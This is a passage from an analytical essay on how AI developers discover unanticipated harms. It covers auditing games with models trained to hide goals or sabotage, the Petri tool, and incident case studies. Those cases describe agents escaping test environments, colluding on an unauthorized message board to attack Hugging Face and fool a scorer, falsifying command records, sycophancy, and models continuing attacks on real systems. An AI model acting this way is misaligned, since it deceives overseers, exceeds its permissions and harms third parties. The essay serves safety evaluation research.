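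Repeated sampling can also give false reassurance. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports that estimates of a prompt's failure rate stabilize after about 20 to 50 answers, and suggests that testers could then stop. This saves money when failures are common. But a prompt that fails once in 1,000 answers has a 95% chance of producing no failures in 50, in which case its estimated failure rate would settle at zero.

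### Failures that nobody recognises

All these methods need someone to recognise a failure on seeing it. Suppose a judge notices only a fraction d of the failures. The rate of recorded failures is then p × d, and the rule of three becomes

p ≈ 3 / (n × d)

If the judge detects every failure, 3,000 clean runs give an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate. That bound rises to 1% if the judge detects only one failure in ten, and the runs give no bound on any kind of failure that the judge never detects.

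For a known harm, a developer can measure d by giving the judge some examples. This is much harder for an unspecified harm, and d probably varies a lot from one harm to another. Most people would recognise a deleted database as a failure even if it wasn't on their list. Emotional dependence on a chatbot is harder to recognise because each conversation may look friendly and helpful, and the harm appears only over months. Testers who mark conversations one at a time could therefore examine a million of them and record no failures.

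Li and colleagues use a cheap automated judge for some of the marking and a more reliable judge to correct it. This accounts for the automated judge's mistakes, provided the more reliable judge can recognize a failure.

### Tests that differ from use

The estimates also apply only to the kind of use the tests sampled. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas point out that a bug on the sign-in screen affects far more users than ten bugs in an obscure menu, so they want the bug reports to come from real users. When a program generates random inputs instead, the same formula estimates what that program would find next, which may be very different from the bugs users will encounter.

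A red team has the same limitation. If ten English speakers keep finding the same failures, the number of failures seen only once will fall towards zero, and so will the Good–Turing estimate. A Welsh speaker might still find a new failure within minutes. A low estimate may therefore mean that the team has run out of ideas. Bengio and colleagues note that a red team's membership and instructions can significantly influence what it finds.

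Trial releases to a small group of users help, but use changes afterwards as people discover what a model can do and connect it to new tools. Li and colleagues' method can correct for a known difference between tests and use, but not for uses that don't exist yet.

A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. If it then follows a single strategy of appearing safe, 3,000 clean runs all result from that strategy, and treating them as independent greatly exaggerates the evidence that the model is safe.

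### Attackers choose their inputs

Attackers search for failures that ordinary users would encounter only by chance. Suppose only one prompt in 10 billion makes a model reveal dangerous instructions. Random testing would almost certainly miss it, and the rule of three would correctly give a low average rate. But an attacker who finds the prompt can use it a thousand times and post it online, so the average rate would no longer indicate the risk.

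*SCARCE* (2026) estimates the chance of a safety violation when a given fraction of users are adversarial. This is more realistic than treating all users alike, but the developer has to specify the fraction and how the attackers behave. A new attack method can make both this estimate and Jones and colleagues' forecasts too low, since their simulated attackers don't adapt to the model's answers.

Skilled testers can also search deliberately for ways to break a model, and their failure to find one can be strong evidence that the model is safe. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* gives an example with invented rates, in which a red team would break an unsafe model nine times in ten and an acceptably safe one only one time in ten. A single unsuccessful campaign is then nine times as likely if the model is acceptably safe than if it is unsafe. With a fixed set of prompts, it would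 take about 4,400 results without a harm to get equally strong evidence that the harm occurs once in 2,000 prompts rather than once in 1,000.

The calculation depends on how often the team would break an unsafe model. Past success against other models is a poor guide if the new danger is of a different kind. A developer can measure the team's success rate more directly by giving the team a model with a hidden flaw without saying what the flaw is.

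## Experiments in which testers were not told what to look for

Since 2025, researchers have run tests called auditing games. They train a model to have a hidden flaw, keep the flaw secret from the testers, and count how often the testers find it.

### A model with a secret goal

Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an influential early auditing game in 2025. Developers often train a language model with a reward model, a second program that scores its answers. Reward models have biases, like an examiner who gives extra marks for neat handwriting. Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit such biases and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams of auditors then investigated the model without knowing its goal, and three identified it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

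This is a clear case of people finding something nobody had described to them. Four teams are too few to give a useful success rate, since the result is compatible with any rate from about 20% to 99%. Gaming a reward is also a familiar worry in AI safety, so an experienced team could have guessed the general type of flaw.

Success seems to depend on what the testers can examine. Anthropic later published a replication of the model and found that simple methods based only on the model's inputs and outputs didn't uncover the goal. A feature inside the network, related to learning from rewards, became active when the model exploited the biases. But no team played the game with this replica, so it is unclear whether one would have understood what the feature meant. Sheshadri and colleagues mention another game in which testers who could see only inputs and outputs failed to identify models that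 were underperforming on purpose.

A human team can play a particular game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. There are also too few expert auditors to produce reliable statistics.

### Replacing the teams with AI agents

AI agents can start afresh every time. Three of them appear in Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025.

The first agent investigates one model in depth. It can talk to the model, search its training data and examine its internal workings. In one run, it hypothesized that the model recommended bottled water too often, and its tests confirmed this. In the game that the human teams had played, the agent found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts. It tended to stick with an early idea. When Anthropic ran many copies in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

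Running more copies of the agent helps. If each copy had an independent 13% chance of finding the right answer, at least one of ten would find it about 75% of the time, but someone would then have to pick it out from the other copies' mistakes. Anthropic also warns that it used the same game to develop the agent, so the agent may do worse on other models.

The second agent searches broadly, holding hundreds of conversations with a model and looking for anything worrying. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to read the many possibly worrying transcripts it produced, so the search still takes a lot of skilled labour. A reader who commented on the post complained that the agents had missed two of the more dangerous behaviours, deliberately doing poor research and writing code that only appears to pass its tests. The agents did find self-promotion, which the reader also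 considered dangerous. It may have been easier to find because it shows up in almost any conversation, while a model can sabotage research only when somebody gives it research to do.

The third agent starts with a named behaviour and writes a test for it. In 88% of runs, the test could distinguish models that had the behaviour from models that didn't. The 88% comes from a different task than the 42% and seven-out-of-ten figures, so it doesn't show how much naming the behaviour helps. It fits the common view that testing for a known problem is easier than finding an unknown one.

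### Petri and its starting scenarios

In October 2025, Anthropic released a free tool that grew out of this work. A test with Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) has four steps:

1. A person writes a "seed", a short description of a scenario to try.
2. An auditor model invents the details, such as documents and tools, and talks to the model under test.
3. A judge model scores the conversation on 36 qualities.
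4. A person reads the conversations with the most interesting scores.

The first release of Petri came with 111 seeds, which Anthropic tried on 14 models. Five models took turns as auditor and as judge, producing 555 conversations and 2,775 sets of scores for each model tested. Anthropic's researchers also used Petri to rebuild, in about 15 minutes, a test that had originally taken them more than an afternoon to build.

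Most seeds name a danger. One asks the auditor to pose as a hospital administrator and see whether the model disables a monitoring system. Others are much more open, such as one that tells the auditor to try to get the model to act misaligned while communicating only with up and down arrows. Anthropic found that vague instructions rarely work well, because current models are poor at inventing realistic scenarios from scratch. They are better at varying a scenario that a person has written. Anthropic therefore advises users to be specific. It says that naming the behaviour can make the auditor more reliable, but can also lead it to push the model towards that behaviour unrealistically.

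The judge depends less on a list because its 36 qualities include broad ones, such as "misaligned behaviour" and "needs attention", meant to catch anything worrying. These broad scores can be unreliable, since the judge can miss subtle problems and flag harmless conduct. GPT-5 also seemed to rate other OpenAI models more leniently than the other judges did. When the same judge scored the same conversations twice, the correlation between the two sets of scores was typically between 0.75 and 0.85.

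Artificial scenarios are another weakness, since a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) reports how hard it is to tell Petri's coding tests from real use. Giving the auditor real instructions, tools and code raised the average "realism win rate" from 4.6% to 32.8%, but didn't significantly change how often the models cheated. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) also includes 70 new scenarios and measures to make tests more realistic.

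Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, according to the company's *Donating open source Petri*. Petri's coverage depends heavily on who writes the seed instructions.

### Fifty-six models with something to hide

An experiment with one hidden goal in one model can't show which kinds of flaw a search tends to miss, so Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours, each in four models trained in different ways. The behaviours include flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and inventing citations about AI safety. The researchers also trained the models not to admit to their behaviour when asked.

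An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and fairly cheap model, investigated each of the 56 models 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of 11,648 investigations, far more than human teams could do. The agent ended each investigation with up to ten guesses. A program that had the correct answer counted the investigation as a success if any guess was right.

| What the agent could use besides ordinary conversation | Success rate |
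|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A second model that writes varied texts for the tested model to continue | 58.0% |
| Summaries of Petri conversations based on its standard seeds | 30.9% |
| A version of the model with its internal activity adjusted towards honesty | 22.3% |

The agent's success varied widely between behaviours, which the averages don't show. It reliably found flattery through ordinary conversation, because the model flattered people in most of its answers. It rarely found a behaviour that appeared only when the user was a researcher at Anthropic. When another tool had the model write typical user messages, many of the imaginary users claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent then found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 investigations of some models.

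The models' training also made a large difference. Averaged over all tools, the success rate was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest. In the hardest group, no tool raised the rate by more than about two percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that nobody knows which group is most like a future frontier model, so a developer can't just apply one of these rates.

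Petri's standard seeds mostly concern dramatic kinds of sabotage, which few of the planted behaviours resemble. The summaries helped the agent notice that a model was deferring to users who were wrong, which it found in 41 of 64 investigations, compared with 17 without them. But the agent caught a model that withheld information to protect animals in only 37 of 64 investigations, down from 60. Agents that read the summaries asked the model about a third as many questions of their own, and half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. So a list of the wrong threats can make a search worse. The overall loss was under five percentage points, and seeds covering a wider range of behaviours might well have helped.

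Other tools also produced false leads. Models adjusted towards honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these confessions. The agent also mistook one model's growing enthusiasm during a conversation for flattery, even though the Petri summaries described it accurately.

AuditBench can't show how often the agent would report a planted behaviour in a model that has none, because all 56 test models have one. Every investigation ends in guesses, so a developer who ran the agent on a new model would get a list of suspicions whether or not anything was wrong.

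### Adding models with nothing planted

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and included two innocent versions without this training. The saboteurs mostly behaved normally on work unrelated to Anthropic, and they were not trained to hide their behavior from an audit.

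Petri produced about 2,100 conversations from about 700 seeds, using the same settings that Anthropic would use before a real release. Samuel Bowman, who does this job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide which of the five models were saboteurs. He classified all five correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for the others.

Random guessing would classify all five models correctly one time in 32, or one time in ten if the auditor knew that three were saboteurs. The result is therefore encouraging, but five models are too few to establish an error rate. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, finding all three saboteurs is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 37%, and clearing both innocent models is compatible with a false alarm rate as high as 78%.

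The automated part of the audit did much worse without Bowman. Its summary reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The judge had correctly flagged conversations in which the other two sabotaged work or stated that they intended to, but those conversations got lost among thousands of others, many showing milder misconduct. Bowman found them by reading the conversations with the highest scores. An average is a poor summary of a rare and serious problem because one conversation can matter more than the other 2,000.

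One of Bowman's most useful guides was a score for "bizarre" behaviour that nobody had prompted. The score doesn't refer to sabotage or any other particular harm, so it could also lead a tester to a harm nobody had named. But Bowman knew he was looking for sabotage, and Petri had a separate score for sabotage of Anthropic.

### One model inventing tasks for another

All these searches look for bad tendencies. A model may also have a dangerous ability that it has no tendency to use, and testers may never think to check for it. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) use one model, the "scientist", to generate tasks that reveal what another model, the "subject", can and can't do.

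The scientist starts with a few trivial tasks, such as repeating a greeting. In each round, it receives a sample of the tasks so far, proposes a new type of task, and writes code to set and score it. It discards any proposal too similar to earlier ones. Otherwise the subject attempts the task several times, and the result goes into an archive that the scientist draws on in later rounds.

With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks at about 10 cents each. The tasks covered 25 areas, including code, law and puzzles. GPT-4o solved a 17-clue logic riddle that Lu and colleagues couldn't find online, but failed to carry out three arithmetic operations in a row. Human testers come across surprises like these by trial and error.

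The choice of scientist strongly affected the results. Claude Sonnet 3.5, as the scientist, found 2,873 new tasks for the same subject in the same number of rounds. Many were stranger, such as designing a language for a species that communicates by echoes. Lu and colleagues suggest using several scientists together. After 5,000 rounds with GPT-4o, about 20% of its proposals were still new, so by the logic of the Good–Turing estimate the search was far from finished.

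Human reviewers judged 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. They also largely agreed with the automatic scoring, which had an F1 score of 0.86. F1 combines the share of answers marked correct that really were correct with the share of correct answers that were marked correct, and a perfect score is 1. The automatic judge accepted slightly too many answers, and it agreed least with people on very difficult tasks. This is a serious weakness for safety testing, because an ability that creates a new danger is likely to involve difficult tasks.

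No one had planted an ability in GPT-4o for the method to find, so Lu and colleagues can show that it finds many things, but not what share of the important ones it finds. The tasks were also single text exchanges, so this version couldn't discover what a model can do over several days with access to a computer.

### What the searchers already knew

In each of these experiments, the testers had some idea of what to search for, and a person or program could recognise a result.

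| Experiment | What the search was for | What counted as a result |
|---|---|---|
| The 2025 game | A hidden goal | A match with the planted goal |
| AuditBench | A hidden behaviour | One of ten guesses that matched the planted behaviour |
| The sabotage game | Models that sabotage Anthropic | A correct label for each model |
| Petri | Misconduct in scenarios that people wrote | A high score from a judge model, then a person's opinion |
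| Automated Capability Discovery | Anything a model can or can't do | A new task that the model consistently solves or fails |

Testers sometimes had only a very broad idea of what to look for. "A hidden behaviour" covers flattery, loyalty to a foreign state and a fondness for inanimate objects. I think an agent's finding one of these without a hint refutes the strict version of the objection, that every search needs a description of the threat, at least for behaviour that a tester recognises as odd or bad on seeing it.

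But the agent only had to describe the behaviour, and a program checked its guesses against the known answer. Auditors in a real audit have no known answer to check against, so they have to decide which of, say, ten suspicions to spend a week investigating, and they may choose the wrong one.

Automated Capability Discovery comes closest to finding a harm that its testers don't know about, because its search isn't limited to things people already consider bad. But it has no way of recognising harm. Suppose one of the 1,330 tasks showed that a model could predict which small changes to a city's water treatment would make people ill without setting off an alarm. The archive would record this as a solved chemistry problem. A water engineer might recognise the danger, but probably none would be reading the archive.

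A harmful tendency is in one respect easier to find than a harmful ability, because behavior such as sabotage is visible in the transcript. A harmful ability may look like an ordinary correct answer, and the harm depends on what someone later does with that answer. None of these experiments tested whether a search could uncover such an ability.

### How well planted flaws represent real ones

Software engineers have long planted bugs in their own programs to estimate how many real ones are left. If the testers find a certain share of the planted bugs, the engineers assume that they have also found about that share of the real ones:

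estimated real flaws = real flaws found ÷ share of planted flaws found

Anthropic's broad search found seven of ten planted behaviours in a set of models. Suppose a search with the same detection rate also found 14 real, unplanted flaws. The estimated total would be 14 ÷ 0.7 = 20 real flaws, leaving about six unfound. But with only ten planted behaviours, finding seven is compatible with a true detection rate from about 35% to 93%, which would put the total anywhere from 15 to 40.

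The larger uncertainty is whether real flaws are as easy to find as planted ones. Sheshadri and colleagues think the flaws they planted may be easier to find, because training a model on one narrow behaviour leaves clear traces inside it, while a real flaw may arise more diffusely. They also report that models that had learned their behaviour from documents about it admitted to it in response to 51% of test prompts before being trained not to confess, and about 2% after the strongest version of that training.

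Somebody also had to think of every planted flaw. The testers weren't told what the flaws were, but they and the people who planted them came from a small community with similar ideas about what can go wrong. Marks worked on the original game, AuditBench and the sabotage game, and Bowman worked on the last two. If both groups overlook the same kind of flaw, nobody plants it, so the testers' failure to look for it doesn't lower the hit rate. The nuclear engineers' problem with shared causes therefore applies to the planted test as well as to the defences.

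Developers could reduce this problem by having outsiders plant the flaws. A nurse, a fraud investigator and a schoolteacher would probably choose behaviours that an AI researcher wouldn't. The hit rate would then be more informative about unfamiliar flaws, though the outsiders could still plant only flaws they had thought of.

AuditBench's "emotional bond" models secretly try to get users attached to them, which is a version of a harm that once had no name. The agent reliably noticed this through ordinary conversation. But by 2026, many people had written about emotional dependence on chatbots, and the agent had presumably learned from some of that writing. A harder test would give a judge trained only on text from before a harm was named transcripts in which that harm occurs. If the judge flagged them, that would be much better evidence that a search can recognise an unspecified harm.

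### Findings nobody planted

Some of these searches also found problems that nobody had planted, which partly answers the worry about planted flaws. In the sabotage game, one of the two innocent models gave a clearly false and misleading report while it was supposed to be monitoring another system, though Treutlein and colleagues hadn't trained it to do that. Bowman counted the report as a warning sign, and auditors would have followed it up in a real audit.

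AuditBench would count a discovery like this as a failure. Its models started from Llama 3.3, which has quirks of its own, and AuditBench marks an agent wrong if it reports one of these instead of the planted behaviour. The published hit rates therefore measure only how well a search finds what the researchers hid.

Anthropic's broad search also found Claude's "spiritual bliss" state, in which long conversations between copies of the model drift towards gratitude and mysticism. Few people would have put this on a list of things to look for. Anthropic reported it because it was strange, but it isn't clearly a harm, and someone still has to work out whether it matters.

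While running Petri with varied seeds, Anthropic saw models try to report wrongdoing to outsiders after receiving powerful tools and instructions to act on their own. Anthropic had already studied this kind of whistleblowing, so the general problem was known. The researchers then followed up on these conversations by changing one detail at a time. Models sometimes tried to report a company even when its conduct was explicitly harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets or dumping clean water in the ocean. The open search had led to an ordinary test of a clear question, which showed that the models were responding partly to how suspicious the story sounded.

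All of these findings stood out when somebody read the transcript. A false report contradicts the facts, and mysticism is odd in a conversation between two computer programs. Emotional dependence may not stand out in any one conversation.

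## Harms that came to light by accident or in use

Real failures, unlike planted ones, leave a record of who knew what and when. For each one, we can ask whether anyone had named the harm beforehand, whether a test for it existed, whether an open-ended check detected it, and whether anyone acted. In most of the cases below, somebody knew enough to make the harm at least partly foreseeable.

### An update that flattered its users

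In late April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of what went wrong.

A second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), acknowledges that no test before release measured sycophancy, although the company's published rules for model behaviour already discouraged it and staff had been discussing the risk for a while. OpenAI's researchers were also studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but that work wasn't yet part of the release process. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users.

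OpenAI did have an open-ended check, called a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to each model before launch to see how it behaves. Some of them said that this model "felt" slightly off, but their worries were more about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. The model had scored well on the standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it, so OpenAI launched it. The company later called that the wrong decision. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, thinks the biggest mistake was overruling the testers on the basis of the automated tests and the user trial.

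The trial was a poor guide because people often like flattery. A model may do better in a test of what users prefer because it has become more helpful or because it has become more sycophantic, and the result can't distinguish the two. The update also used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, which OpenAI thinks probably made the problem worse. Each change in the update had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early view was that they caused trouble in combination. A HAZOP team can miss this kind of accident by considering one deviation at a time.

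A tester's unease about an update is stronger evidence of a problem if testers rarely feel uneasy about updates that turn out fine, but OpenAI gives no figure for how often they do. It has nevertheless promised to block future launches on such evidence, even when the metrics look good, and to add tests for sycophancy.

OpenAI found the problem after two days of watching early use and began withdrawing the update on the Monday. A slower harm, such as emotional dependence, could have gone unnoticed for much longer.

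### Tests that were too short

A test for a harm can also miss it, for example when the test consists of single questions and the model's safeguards weaken over a long conversation. OpenAI was already testing how its models answered questions about suicide when the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued the company in August 2025. The company then acknowledged that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and could become less reliable in long ones.

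OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar gap involving a model designed to work alone for long periods. OpenAI had instructed the model to post some results only on the company's internal Slack, but the instructions for the public contest it was working on were to post results on the website GitHub. The model spent an hour getting around the restrictions on its test environment and then posted the results publicly. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task.

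Models that break out of a test environment are a familiar worry, but OpenAI's existing tests hadn't captured this behaviour. Staff noticed it because they were monitoring a limited internal release. They paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, and added a monitor that reviews a whole session instead of one action at a time. When they replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more misconduct and missed only incidents that OpenAI judged minor. This is good evidence that the safeguards work on those failures, but weaker evidence that they would work on new kinds. OpenAI concluded that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior".

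The company quickly closed the public post, but other contestants had already seen it, and several later records used its method. The method was a faster way to train a small language model, and it hurt nobody. Closing the post would have been just as ineffective if the model had posted something dangerous.

### Chemists who had never considered misuse

People sometimes overlook a danger in their own work that would be obvious to outsiders. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) describes a small American company that used AI to look for new medicines. Its researchers had spent years predicting which molecules would be toxic so that they could avoid them. It had never occurred to them that someone might misuse the same software until a Swiss government laboratory invited the company to a conference on how new technology might affect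 chemical and biological weapons.

To prepare their talk, the researchers tried using the software to design toxic molecules. Within hours, it had proposed thousands that it predicted would be highly toxic, including known chemical weapons. The researchers made none of them, and they published a warning that left out important details.

Chemical weapons had been a named harm for more than a century, but the researchers with the software hadn't connected them to their own work, so they had no test for misuse. The invitation prompted them to make the connection, much as the nurse in the hospital example knew something the analysts didn't. To turn a list of predicted molecules into a weapon, someone would still have to make the substance, and it would have to work as predicted. The episode is therefore much better evidence that the researchers had overlooked a threat than that the threat was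 severe.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents carried out the July 2026 break-in during a cybersecurity test. The break-in combined a danger OpenAI was measuring with one the company apparently hadn't considered.

OpenAI was running the test, called ExploitGym, because it considered cyberattacks a serious risk. Cheating was also a familiar problem, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces it to a game-playing program from a decade earlier. The company had tested and validated the isolated environment that the agents escaped from. OpenAI had already identified these threats, but its precautions against them failed.

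ExploitGym measured whether the agents could find and use security flaws, not whether they would attack a real company to get a better score. OpenAI later wrote a test for that tendency and found that the tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT's customers get.

The agents' cooperation was harder to foresee. They were supposed to work separately, but *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board in less than a week. About 700 joined the attack. Some agents assigned work to others, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official tool, and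 it thinks the habit spread to situations where the tool was switched off.

Impossible tasks played a large part. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. The agents had found a way to produce the answers within hours, but they believed that an automated scorer would check how they got them. According to Wijk and colleagues, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the scorer. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't make that check, so the attack gained them nothing.

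In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) lists five things she had misunderstood when she began investigating, even though she had already read OpenAI's first announcement. They include the number of agents, their motive and their willingness to make sacrifices for each other. Testers who had to imagine the attack beforehand would probably have done worse than a specialist who knew it had happened.

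The general idea wasn't new, though. Her fellow investigator Greenblatt had co-written a paper in 2023 that considered whether copies of a model might collude when one checks another's work. Some researchers had therefore considered the possibility that copies of a model might cooperate against their developer, but probably not that hundreds of agents with separate tasks would set up a message board and divide the work.

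### Warnings that did not stop the tests

OpenAI didn't need to have predicted the message board, because its staff saw it in use weeks before the attack. Its technical report gives the sequence:

| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the board |
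| 27 June | Unusual network activity, which they traced to ExploitGym and the board | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
| 4–5 July | An outage caused by the agents, then signs that the agents had taken control of a shared service | Staff blocked the known routes, and cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19–20 July | Suspicious use of internal credentials | Staff stopped the test and connected it to the attack of 11–13 July |

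Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company "missed and failed to act on" several warnings. People and monitoring tools had detected something strange without a description of the threat, but nobody with enough authority understood what it meant. An earlier valve failure went unheeded in the same way before the Three Mile Island accident. OpenAI's warnings may have been harder to interpret because the activity was labeled a hacking test, where odd network traffic is less alarming.

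OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but didn't run them on these tests. It says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at recognising such behaviour. Still, some of the reasoning would have been hard to misread. One agent called the board's activity "clearly unethical" and declined to take part. A monitor could flag that sentence even if no one had told it to look for message boards.

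Monitors also need accurate records. In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined, an agent had made the record show one command while a different one ran. The cases they found were small experiments aimed at the automated scorer and were easy to spot, but the investigators couldn't rule out that they had missed subtler ones.

### Six runs among 141,006

OpenAI's announcement on 21 July gave other developers something specific to look for. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own cybersecurity tests for models that had reached the internet when they shouldn't have. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems, the earliest dating from April.

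A misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left some machines connected to the internet, although the models' instructions said they were offline. In four runs, a model attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. It eventually recognised that the system was real but continued. In another run, a different model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. In the remaining run, a third model stopped once it concluded that its target was real.

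Cyberattacks were a named threat, and the tests were meant to measure the ability to carry them out. But nobody had properly checked that the test machines were offline. Anthropic had three months of transcripts that recorded the attacks but hadn't noticed them, and neither had the two victims it managed to reach.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so someone who read 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing an attack. Once Anthropic knew what to search for, it found all three incidents by the second day.

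### How an incident becomes a test

Reporting and monitoring can turn an unspecified threat into a specified one in four steps:

1. Someone notices something odd and reports it to a person who can act.
2. Investigators describe what happened precisely enough for others to recognise it.
3. Developers search their past records for the same thing.
4. Testers write an evaluation for it, and engineers set monitors to watch for it.

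OpenAI's response in June failed at the first step, and the test continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it. The company now expects staff to pause an activity if it triggers one of the most severe alerts and they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Staff therefore need a reason to let the activity continue, which is a much better default when nobody understands what is happening.

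The second step takes more work than a news report. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents. Its entry on the Anthropic case, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), attributes the attacks to misconfigured test environments. That gives other developers enough reason to check their network settings, but it doesn't explain why one model continued after recognising a real target. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, wants outsiders to find out whether particular training runs caused the behaviour and whether the planned fixes would work. METR accepts that a full investigation could take months.

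Wijk and colleagues' shorter investigation was limited to six days at OpenAI and an agreed set of questions, which left out whether the incident was part of a broader pattern. The transcripts were so long that AI agents had to do most of the reading, at a computing cost of about $400,000. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. The investigators found errors in the agents' work and couldn't rule out that the agents had misled them on purpose.

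Customers can also ask for some of this. CSIS recommends that government agencies buying frontier systems require incident reports, activity logs and repeated evaluations, since tests before release can't predict every risk.

### When the first incident is the worst

Developers can learn from incidents only if the early ones are survivable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a certain kind of failure does little damage 99 times in 100 and catastrophic damage once. A developer that fixes the problem after its first occurrence runs a 1% risk of catastrophe, while one that lets it happen ten times runs a risk of about 10%. But if half of all such failures are catastrophic, even the developer that fixes the problem after its first occurrence runs a 50% risk.

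An escaping model may belong to the first kind, since OpenAI's agents had reached the internet without permission weeks before they attacked anyone. An engineered pandemic is closer to the second. Failed attempts might come first, and a developer could watch for them in its users' conversations. But its staff would have to know what an attempt looks like, so they would already need some of the description that monitoring was supposed to supply.

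Cotra doubts that the next warning will be as clear as the one in July. The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, and she thinks they could easily have hidden more from people if they had tried. She also writes that the incident "feels like" more than half the way to an AI takeover that begins inside a developer. That is a personal impression, and others could reasonably give a much higher or lower figure, but her point about concealment doesn't depend on it. If a model hid its failures from investigators, nobody would learn from the small early incidents, and a large one could follow.

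### What the cases leave out

| Case | Had anyone named the harm? | Was there a test for it? | Did an open-ended check notice it? | Did anyone act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy update, 2025 | Yes | No | Yes, vaguely | Only after release, within days |
| Suicide safeguards in long chats, 2025 | Yes | Yes, but the safeguards still failed in some long chats | Unclear | OpenAI acknowledged the weakness after a death |
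| Drug-discovery software, 2022 | Yes, but not these researchers | No | Yes, after an outsider's invitation | Yes, with a published warning |
| OpenAI's long-running model, 2026 | Yes, in general terms | Existing tests missed it | Yes, during limited internal use | Yes, by pausing access |
| Hugging Face: cyberattack | Yes | Yes, for ability | Yes, through security alerts | Not enough to prevent the attack |
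| Hugging Face: agents cooperating | Only in general terms | Apparently not | Yes, in late May | Not enough to prevent the attack |
| Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, 2026 | Yes | Yes, for ability | No | Only after OpenAI's disclosure |

In every row of the table, someone had named the harm, at least in general terms. This doesn't show that unnamed harms are rare, because the table can't include harms that nobody has recognised, and harms with names are more likely to be included since they are easier to recognise, report and find in a search.

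The fourth column has a similar bias. After an accident, investigators search the records for missed warnings and often find some. Few people search the records of a successful launch to count the testers who said something felt off, so the table can't show how often a vague warning is right.

The record of these harms includes only what companies disclosed or what came out in some other way. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautions in *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* that two disclosures in nine days don't establish an industry pattern. They also don't rule one out, because a developer that hasn't searched its records has nothing to disclose. Anthropic's count of such incidents went from zero to three in two days in July 2026, although the attacks had begun in April.
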